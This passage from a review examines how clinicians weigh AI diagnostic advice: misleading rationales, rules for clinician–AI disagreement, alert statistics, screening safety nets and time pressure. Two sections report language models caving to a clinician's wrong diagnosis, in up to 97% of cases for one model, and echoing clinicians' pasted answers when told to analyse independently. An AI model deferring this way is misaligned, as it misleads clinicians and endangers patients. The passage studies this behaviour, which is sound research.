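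Overall, the rationales raised the students' scores by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). At these rates, they would do more good than harm whenever the AI was right in more than about 44% of cases. The students gained because the AI was usually right, and the rationales didn't help them recognise when it was wrong. Even with wrong advice, a rationale made them more certain of their answers (0.886 against 0.840, on a scale where 1 is complete certainty). Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't protect them either. When the AI offered two drugs with a percentage for each, adding a rationale to wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 when it named a single drug.

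Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical placements, to answer 25 exam questions with no explanation, with correct AI explanations or with misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from true statements and drew a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

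| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm more than correct ones help. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the questions were so hard. If they had five options, as US licensing questions often do, guessing would score 20%. Correct explanations raised students' scores only two points above the control group's, so they cannot have been very informative. Better explanations or easier questions might have produced a real gain, as they did in Khanna's experiment.

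The evidence that explanations steered the students is more convincing. Based on the figures in the table, students chose the promoted wrong answer in about 64% of all questions when an explanation supported it, and in about 20% when they had no explanation. They also felt equally confident with true and false explanations, so they could not use their confidence to detect the false ones.

A rationale can contain accurate facts and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. A student who checks each statement against the chart may find them all true and accept the diagnosis for that reason. It would make sense to teach students to look for what the rationale leaves out, such as a symptom the proposed disease can't explain, but none of these experiments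 tried that.

### Does experience help clinicians judge a rationale?

Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital asked ten readers to interpret 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, with better-written rationales, a reader who had rejected 30% of correct suggestions would reject about 25%, and one who had accepted 30% of wrong suggestions would accept about 42%.

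In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a mass in a 50-year-old woman's chest wall was a synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first missed a dangerous fungal infection, but all five got it right after reading the model's excellent rationale. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so other differences between the cases may partly explain the pattern.

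A larger study found a sharper difference between experts and beginners. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, rationales from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

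Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Xu suggests that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. In support of this view, physicians, like lay people, became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, particularly if it came with a written rationale. Their resistance to the AI's advice seems to have depended partly on having thought about the case first.

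Some researchers think rationales help experts catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* bases this argument on an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer.

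The detailed results don't support the argument very well. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a short answer. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), which accounts for some of the improvement. A third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, did worst. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. These rates are based on very few cases, because GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format. Still, the radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so asking clinicians which explanations they like is a poor way to choose a format.

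### What to teach about a system's general behaviour

If an explanation can't reliably show that advice is wrong, it helps to know beforehand when the system is likely to be wrong. A clinician who knew that the biased model in Jabbour's trial gave high pneumonia scores to everyone over 80 could have discounted those scores without a heat map. Trials of training that teaches users a model's weak spots are covered later. Basic facts about a system are useful even when nobody has identified its weak spots.

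COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego, for example, predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, so an alert about a patient who looks well is not necessarily a mistake. It uses only measurements and basic facts from the chart, so a nurse who sees blotchy skin, or hears from a patient's daughter that he has stopped making sense, has information that the model lacks. The model may also have used a laboratory result that the nurse has not yet seen. Knowing the model's inputs gives her a specific reason for a disagreement and something to check.

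The training population also matters. If developers trained a model on adults in general wards, clinicians have more reason to doubt its scores for children or women who have just given birth, however sensible the listed factors look.

Clinicians also need to know how often an alert is right on their own ward, and they may not learn this from experience. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians did an exercise in judging how far they could trust an AI's list of diagnoses. The exercise did not make their own diagnoses more accurate, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

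The calculation is easy to teach with whole numbers. Take an alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients on each of two wards:

| | Ward where 5% have sepsis | Ward where 1% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 6 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 24% | about 6% |
| Sepsis among patients without an alert | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 4 of 895 (0.4%) |

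Both wards use the same software, which would show the same explanation for the same measurements. But an alert is about four times as likely to be right on the first ward. A nurse who moves between the wards should interpret alerts differently on each, though nothing on the screen will indicate this.

Clinicians can do this faster at the bedside with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger the alert divided by the share of patients without it who do, here 60% ÷ 10% = 6. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by this ratio. On the first ward, the odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, which is a probability of 24%. On the second, they rise from 1:99 to 6:99, or about 6%. Although only about 6% of alerts on the second ward are right, an alert there still means that the patient's risk is about six times the ward's average. That may justify going to look at her, even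 if it would not justify treatment by itself.

The share of alerts that are right depends on the alert threshold. If the hospital raised the threshold until sensitivity fell to 40% and specificity rose to 97%, about 41% of alerts on the first ward would be right, but the system would miss 30 of the 50 patients with sepsis instead of 20. Staff who know only that the alerts have "become more accurate" could feel falsely reassured when no alert appears.

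Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model added little information in the outside evaluation that University of Michigan researchers published in 2021. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of just under 2. An alert therefore raised the estimated probability of sepsis from nearly 7% to 12%, whereas the alert in the worked example would have raised it to about 30%.

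The evaluation also found that the model performed much worse than its developer had reported, which is a good reason to teach staff to ask where a figure comes from. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures are therefore for an old version, and two hospitals with "the Epic model" may now have systems that behave differently. Staff need figures for the version and threshold they use, from patients like theirs. The figures also need a date, because performance can change after installation.

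## Whose judgement should prevail when clinician and AI disagree?

A clinician who knows a system's inputs, threshold and error rate can still reach a different conclusion about a patient. Writers on medical ethics have discussed three general rules for such disagreements: follow the system, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another human. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) applies all three to an invented case.

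A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heart rate. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in a minor artery. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. Very small clots may not need it, especially in people who bleed easily, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

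In a hypothetical case, Dr Parker, an experienced physician, wants to monitor a patient closely without giving any drug. PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. They agree on the diagnosis but differ on the treatment, so there may be no single correct answer of the kind most experiments rely on.

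### Following the system

The case for deferring to AI starts with its accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the AI's. A doctor's practical know-how may excuse her from following the system, but she has to justify the exception.

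Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a more evenly matched case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They suggest that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because its developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so Dr Parker would in effect be one doctor disagreeing with a panel.

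Neither paper recommends that clinicians defer to AI without reservation. Bjerring and Busch worry that a doctor who follows a black-box system cannot give the patient the reasons that patient-centred medicine requires. Grote and Berens argue that algorithms have drawbacks as well as benefits, both for what doctors can know and for what they owe patients.

The argument from accuracy has grown stronger since these papers appeared. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI alone beat doctors who had access to the same AI, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often inflate claims of AI superiority. That objection is weakening, at least for written cases. They also object that a clinician may know things about the patient that the system doesn't, and this holds however good the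 system is. PE-TER compares the patient with similar patients in its data. Dr Parker can see that the patient looks stable, and has heard about a bad experience with anticoagulants. PE-TER's average performance doesn't show whether that information would have changed its recommendation.

Deference also changes how errors spread. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* notes that clinicians' mistakes vary from one clinician to another, whereas an algorithm's affect whole groups of patients wherever hospitals run the same model. If PE-TER underestimated bleeding in people with kidney disease, every hospital that deferred to it would overtreat these patients. The mistake would also be harder to discover, because few doctors would be treating such patients differently.

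### Letting the clinician overrule it

Most official guidance requires that a human can overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, among others. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* defends this on moral grounds, arguing that deciding what should be done for a patient requires someone who can take responsibility for the choice, and that an AI cannot. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students said that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested, accurate algorithm, and 8.4% said that the algorithm's should.

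Overruling is also fast, and it leaves no doubt about who made the decision. (Legal liability is a separate question, covered later.) But a right to overrule gives no guidance on when to use it. It lets Dr Parker reject PE-TER's recommendation whether she has noticed something it missed or simply dislikes algorithms. The right to overrule also relies on clinicians reviewing recommendations well, which AHRQ warns they do not always do.

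Pozzi and colleagues found little research on harm from clinicians wrongly overruling a correct AI. Their example is a 2015 accident at a British theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries after staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system. The accident shows that human control is not automatically the safe option, but it does not indicate how often clinicians wrongly overrule a correct AI.

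### Asking a second human

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The physician in charge can proceed if the AI's diagnosis matches hers, but must get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts hers. They argue that two doctors can explain themselves to each other, correct each other and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI cannot do as equals.

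Some breast-screening services have used a similar arrangement. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), an AI read mammograms in addition to the usual two human readers and flagged some for further human review. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

Whether a second clinician improves on simply following the AI depends on how often the two clinicians make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. If each case is a yes-or-no question, they disagree in 260 cases, with the AI right in 180 and the clinician in 80. A second clinician, also right 80% of the time overall, could settle these disagreements.

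| Rule when clinician and AI disagree | Correct decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Keep the clinician's answer | 800 |
| Follow the AI | 900 |
| Ask a second clinician whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's | 928 |
| Ask a second clinician who is right in only half the cases the first gets wrong | 880 |

Doctors with similar training may well misread the same scans. If so, getting a second opinion produces worse decisions than deferring to the AI, and the department also pays for 260 extra consultations.

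The rule also does nothing when clinician and AI agree on a wrong answer. Jongsma and Sand raised this objection in a reply to Kempt and Nagel, arguing that agreement needs justification too. Agreement does reassure clinicians. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the most common form of agreement was confirmation, in which AI information matched the clinician's existing plan and could make her more confident in it.

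Even so, agreement is often a good sign. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, radiologists and an AI staged 46 rectal cancers. They agreed on 35 and were right about 33 of those. Across all 46 cases, the radiologists made eight errors and the AI nine, which implies that in the 11 disagreements the radiologists were right five times, the AI four times and neither twice. The cases they disagreed on were the difficult ones, and always accepting the radiologists' answer, or always the AI's, would have got more than half of them wrong.

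Kempt and Nagel recognise another weakness, which is that a doctor who looks at the AI's diagnosis first can fit her own to it and so never trigger the rule. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after she has entered her diagnosis, a form of commit-first reading.

In the embolism case, Pozzi and colleagues argue that a second opinion could delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. Delay is a weaker objection here than it would be for a large clot. The patient is stable and Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, so she probably has time to phone a second doctor.

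### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules are mistaken because each replaces the other evidence with the verdict of one authority. They want the clinician to first work out what the disagreement is about, because different sources of disagreement call for different responses.

Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence. If PE-TER works mainly from the scan, it lacks what she learned by examining and talking to the patient, but it may have found a pattern in the scan that she overlooked. She should look for the missing information, for example by checking whether the record PE-TER used included the history of bleeding. She could also repeat a test or refer the patient to a specialist.

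Or they may have the same facts and weigh them differently. Both may consider the earlier bleed, but PE-TER may give it little weight. A difference in weighting is harder to detect, because complex systems rarely show how much weight each factor received.

The dispute may instead be about values. A full dose protects against the clot, while monitoring reduces the risk of a bleed. Doctors can't determine from more data which danger matters more to this patient, but the patient can help them decide. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* leaves open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. In the embolism case, they have a strong reason to do so because the patient has already expressed a fear of the drug.

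Dr Parker might end up choosing a short course of anticoagulant, which neither she nor PE-TER first proposed. Pozzi and colleagues take this to show that a disagreement can improve a decision even when neither original proposal is adopted. But some decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, don't allow a compromise, and a shorter course may bring some of the bleeding risk without the full protection. Their approach also leaves the final decision with Dr Parker, so in practice it is a more demanding version of the clinician's right to overrule the AI.

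They reject any standard protocol because disagreements vary so much. That is reasonable for treatment choices like this one, but less so for a screening service that must handle thousands of similar disagreements a year. Their questions are still useful for teaching: what information does the system have that I don't, what information do I have that it doesn't, and would our conclusions still differ if we had the same facts?

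### Choosing a workflow for each task

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) set the rule for each type of task in advance, based on relative accuracy (how often the AI is right compared with the clinician) and complementarity (how far their errors fall on different cases). These give four zones, each with its own workflow.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a workflow. In the example above, perfect judgement about whom to believe would have produced 980 correct decisions. Now suppose that the clinician also gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong. The two accuracies stay the same, but the AI is right in every disagreement. Following it gives 900 correct decisions, and a clinician who sometimes overrules it can only lower that number. The same reasoning suggests a suitable workflow for each combination:

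| | Mostly the same mistakes | Mostly different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Follow the AI. A routine human check adds little. | Start from the AI's answer, and have the clinician check for its known errors. |
| **Clinician more accurate** | The clinician decides alone. The AI adds little. | The clinician decides, and the AI prompts a second look. |

Dr Parker and PE-TER perform about equally well and detect different things, so they belong in the right-hand column, where combining their judgements makes sense.

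To place a real task in the table, a department needs data from the site where clinicians will do it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 NHS mammograms, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. Their specificity was nearly the same (94.3% and 95.2%). But when the researchers ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that its threshold needed resetting. A department would also need to know which cases the system and the clinicians each get wrong, and few departments routinely collect that data.

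The right workflow can vary even within a single task. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* found that radiologists were least accurate on the scans the AI rated low-risk with the most confidence, because they flagged so many healthy people. The AI's judgement deserves more weight than usual on those scans.

### Why surprising advice is hard to use

*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can only outperform physicians by contradicting them. In the 1,000 cases above, the AI could correct the clinician only in the 180 where she was wrong and it was right. A system that always agreed with her could only make her more confident. Yet physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, so they are least able to use the advice that could help them most. Marwaha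 and colleagues conclude that accurate recommendations are not enough, and suggest structured ways for physicians and algorithms to exchange information.

General practitioners (GPs) coped better than this would predict when Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave them descriptions of imaginary patients and estimates from a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs gave the calculator's estimate as much weight as their own, and its influence did not fall much when the two conflicted. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, 68% of GPs' referral decisions were appropriate after they saw such an estimate, up from 63% before.

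The form of the advice may explain some of this difference. A GP who thinks a patient's cancer risk is 2% can move to 4% after seeing an estimate of 6%. No diagnosis lies halfway between indigestion and a heart attack, but a doctor who suspects indigestion can still partly accept the AI's suggestion of a heart attack by raising her estimate of how likely one is.

### Combining two judgements

Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, and an alert then appears. As in the earlier ward example, the alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. The system leaves 40% of patients with sepsis and 90% of patients without it unflagged, so if no alert appears, she should multiply her odds by 40% ÷ 90%, or about 0.44, which lowers her estimate to about 5%.

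Whether 40% is high enough to treat depends on the harm from each mistake. If missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, and the probability of sepsis is *p*, then withholding treatment has an expected harm of 4*p* and treating has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Treatment is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20%. The clinician would not have treated at 10%, but she should treat now that the alert has raised the probability to 40%.

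| Clinician's own estimate | After an alert | With no alert | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 1% | Don't treat, with or without an alert |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | Treat only if there is an alert |
| 30% | 72% | 16% | Treat only if there is an alert |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | Treat, with or without an alert |

With these figures, the alert should determine the decision only when the clinician's own estimate is between 4% and 36%. She is right to override an alert if her estimate is lower, and to treat without one if it is higher. Whose judgement should prevail therefore depends on how sure she is and how informative the alert is.

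The threshold also makes disputes about values precise. Two doctors who both put the risk at 30% will disagree about treatment if one uses a threshold of 20% and the other 40%. The doctor who uses 40% is judging a missed case to be only one and a half times as bad as needless treatment. A higher threshold for giving an anticoagulant may be right for someone who fears a bleed as much as Dr Parker's patient does.

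The calculation treats the alert as fresh evidence, but the clinician may have reached her 10% by looking at the same fast heart rate and raised temperature that triggered it. She would then be counting them twice. The sensitivity and specificity describe all patients on the ward, whereas she needs to know how accurate the alert is in patients she already judges to have a 10% risk. Many of those patients have a fast heart rate, so many will trigger an alert whether or not they have sepsis. If it fired for 70% of those with sepsis and 45% of those without, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 6, and her estimate would rise only to about 15%, which is below the treatment threshold. If the alert uses only information she has already weighed properly, her estimate should stay at 10%.

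Pozzi and colleagues suggest treating clinician and AI as independent sources if they track different indicators. That is a good start, but different indicators can have the same cause. Poor circulation can cause both blotchy skin and high lactate, so a nurse who sees the skin and a system that uses the lactate are not providing fully independent evidence.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a simpler method: add the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale the result, in effect taking an average. Averaging makes sense when both have interpreted the same data, because it smooths out their individual errors. When their evidence is separate, it moves the estimate too little from the base rate. If a clinician and a system each arrive at 40% for a patient on a ward where 5% have sepsis, the average is 40%, but the combined probability is about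 89% if their evidence is fully independent. Clinicians can't do these sums at every bedside, but before changing her mind a clinician can ask whether the alert is based on anything she hasn't already considered.

### A second look in breast screening

The German study PRAIM shows how a service can build disagreement into routine work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a consensus conference discussed any that either found suspicious. In 260,739 cases, at least one radiologist used an AI-supported viewer. Its "safety net" activated only if the radiologist had judged a scan normal that the AI rated highly suspicious. It then marked the suspicious area and prompted the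 radiologist to reconsider, and she could accept or reject the suggestion. Before using the viewer, radiologists received training that covered how to interpret these alerts.

The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. The service recalled 541 of those women for further tests and diagnosed cancer in 204 (38%), about two and a half times the rate for all recalls in the study (14.9%). The AI prompted the radiologist to reconsider, the radiologist judged whether the prompt was justified, and colleagues then reviewed the cases she accepted. The process therefore uses elements of all three rules. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net cases, compared with 30 seconds on scans that the AI left unclassified.

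Disagreements in the opposite direction rarely turned up cancer. The AI labelled 154,891 scans as normal, and 8,032 of those still went to a consensus conference. Only 20 of these women had cancer, or about one in 400, compared with one in 11 when the safety net appeared. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, recalls would have been 15% lower and cancer detection about 17% higher than without AI. That supports deferring to the AI on scans it labels normal, although those 20 cancers would have been missed.

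Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it mainly for scans already labelled normal, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the system. The study also can't yet show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 suggestions, because any missed cancers may take two or three years to appear.

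### Putting both opinions side by side

Language models allow a fuller comparison of the clinician's and the AI's assessments. In the trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians scored 82% to 85% with AI and 75% without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to produce a table after it and the clinician had each assessed a case. The table listed every diagnosis, whether it came from the clinician, the AI or both, and the evidence for and against it. The clinician could then question the AI before giving a final answer.

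When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts than those who answered first.

The trial can't show how much the table contributed, because Everett and colleagues randomised only the order of the opinions and every clinician had access to the comparison. The 75% came from the first answers of clinicians who had not yet seen the AI's, so some of their later improvement may have come from having a second chance to think. The AI also failed to produce the table in 10% of the cases where it gave the second opinion.

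When clinicians asked the AI second, they pasted their own answers into the conversation, and these influenced the model even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when those diagnoses were in the conversation, and 3% of the time when they were not. Some of the agreement in the table therefore came from the AI repeating the clinicians' answers.

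### When the clinician argues back

Lopez, Everett and colleagues studied this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 published cases to run simulations with 21 versions of eight language models. When the simulated clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some models also repeated dangerous next steps that the clinician had suggested.

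The researchers then had the clinician argue against the model's diagnosis, either for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one or for a plausible alternative when the model was right.

| Model | Gave in when the clinician was right | Gave in when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

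On these figures, how much a clinician can learn from a model giving in depends on the model. GPT-4o gave in almost every time, so its agreement was practically no evidence that she was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was about four times as likely to give in when she was right as when she was wrong. If she had initially thought she and the model were equally likely to be right, its change of mind should have raised her confidence to about 80%. But it held firm in almost three-quarters of the cases where it was wrong, so its continued disagreement was only weak evidence against her.

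Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages may not apply to them. Staff can easily test any model for the same general risk by arguing for a diagnosis they know is wrong and seeing how it responds. Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes restored most or all of the accuracy that the three models tested had lost to misleading notes, without reducing the benefit of good ones.

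Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using easily swayed models get the AI's opinion before entering their own. This seems to conflict with commit-first reading, which protects clinicians from the AI's influence. A clinician can do both by writing down her diagnosis where the model can't see it, asking for the model's opinion, and then comparing the two.

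## How can a disagreement be settled when time is short?

A nurse whose patient is getting worse may not have the several minutes it can take to write down a diagnosis, ask a model for its own and compare the two. Most of the experiments described so far let participants take as long as they liked. The few with a time limit suggest that people rely on AI somewhat more when hurried, and that this is sometimes sensible.

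### What a time limit does to reliance

The most direct evidence from clinicians comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

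| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

In the fourth row, a judgement is correct if it falls on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Experts under time pressure gave the AI slightly more weight. They didn't abandon correct judgements more often. When they did abandon one, their mistakes were larger, but 19 cases are too few to be sure of that difference. Relying on the AI may also have reduced the effect of time pressure on their accuracy. The time limit added 1.7 points to their average error when they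 worked alone and 0.5 when they worked with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

The AI was less helpful for the decision about sequencing. Across both time conditions, experts who followed it moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times. An AI can improve estimates on average and still make decisions worse when estimates are close to the threshold.

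Clinicians can reasonably rely more on AI when time is short, because haste may reduce their accuracy more than the software's. In *The PERFORM Study*, which compared language models with residents in obstetrics and gynaecology, the residents' accuracy fell from 73.2% without a time limit to 49.6% with one, while the models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The timed questions were somewhat harder, but adjusting for this raises the residents' timed score only to 56.5%, still well below their untimed score. A resident who normally gives their own judgement and the AI's equal weight may therefore be right to favour the AI when rushed, provided that it has the same facts.

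The other timed experiments used lay volunteers. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The photographs had disappeared by the time they saw the verdict, so they could not recheck them. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It helped them most at two seconds, but its wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy at every time limit, even though they had already answered once without it. Each time limit included only two wrong verdicts. An earlier experiment by the same team used a face-matching test that proved too easy and found no significant effect.

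People may also keep rushing after time pressure ends. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave lay volunteers logic puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. Once people had worked against the timers, they kept much the same fast style without them. If clinicians do the same, they could carry shortcuts from a busy shift into a quiet one.

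### Simulated emergencies

In hospitals, time pressure often falls on a whole team, and consulting a screen can change how the team talks. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Pakkasjärvi, 2026) reports a pilot trial in Finland with 41 final-year students in eight teams. The teams worked through 18 trauma scenarios with mannequins and models. Four teams could ask ChatGPT-4o mini anything, with no guidance on how to use it.

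Teams with the model were no faster or more accurate than teams without it. All eight teams succeeded in 14 of the scenarios, and in three of the other four the teams with the model did worse. For example, all four teams without the model, but none of the teams with it, could say when a patient with a chest drain needs surgery to open the chest. Facilitators scored teamwork at 5 out of 5 for every team without the model, and at 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the teams with it. They saw students turn to the laptop and read in silence instead of discussing the case. Response times were similar in both groups, probably because reading replaced talking.

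With only eight teams, none of these differences in performance was statistically significant. The facilitators also knew which teams had the model. The students typed short, broad questions in Finnish into a small, free model, and several tasks were more like quiz questions than emergencies. A stronger model would probably give better answers, but a team would still have to stop talking to read them.

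Intensive-care doctors handled bad advice well in a more realistic setting, though without a time limit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of the fluid or the drug, which can be fatal according to the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

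The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92%. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, so doctors might be less likely to stop ordinary errors from a system they trust.

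Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. The doctors did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have rejected the advice because it was far from the plan they had already made, without investigating why it differed. That is quick and works for an absurd dose, but when the conflict is less obvious, a doctor needs to look at the data again.

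### Commit-first reading and its alternatives

In commit-first reading, the clinician examines the case before seeing the AI's advice. She records a definite answer and, ideally, how sure she is of it. The system then shows its advice. If it matches her answer, she can usually move on. If it doesn't, she rechecks the image or chart for whatever would explain the difference and records a final answer. The department keeps her first and final answers and can later check whether her changes helped.

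Commit-first reading is meant to stop the AI's advice from directing the clinician's first search, but she can end up defending her first answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several others. In one, called displacement, the first reader never sees the AI's answer. If the AI disagrees with her, the case goes to a second reader, who doesn't know about the disagreement and whose answer decides the case.

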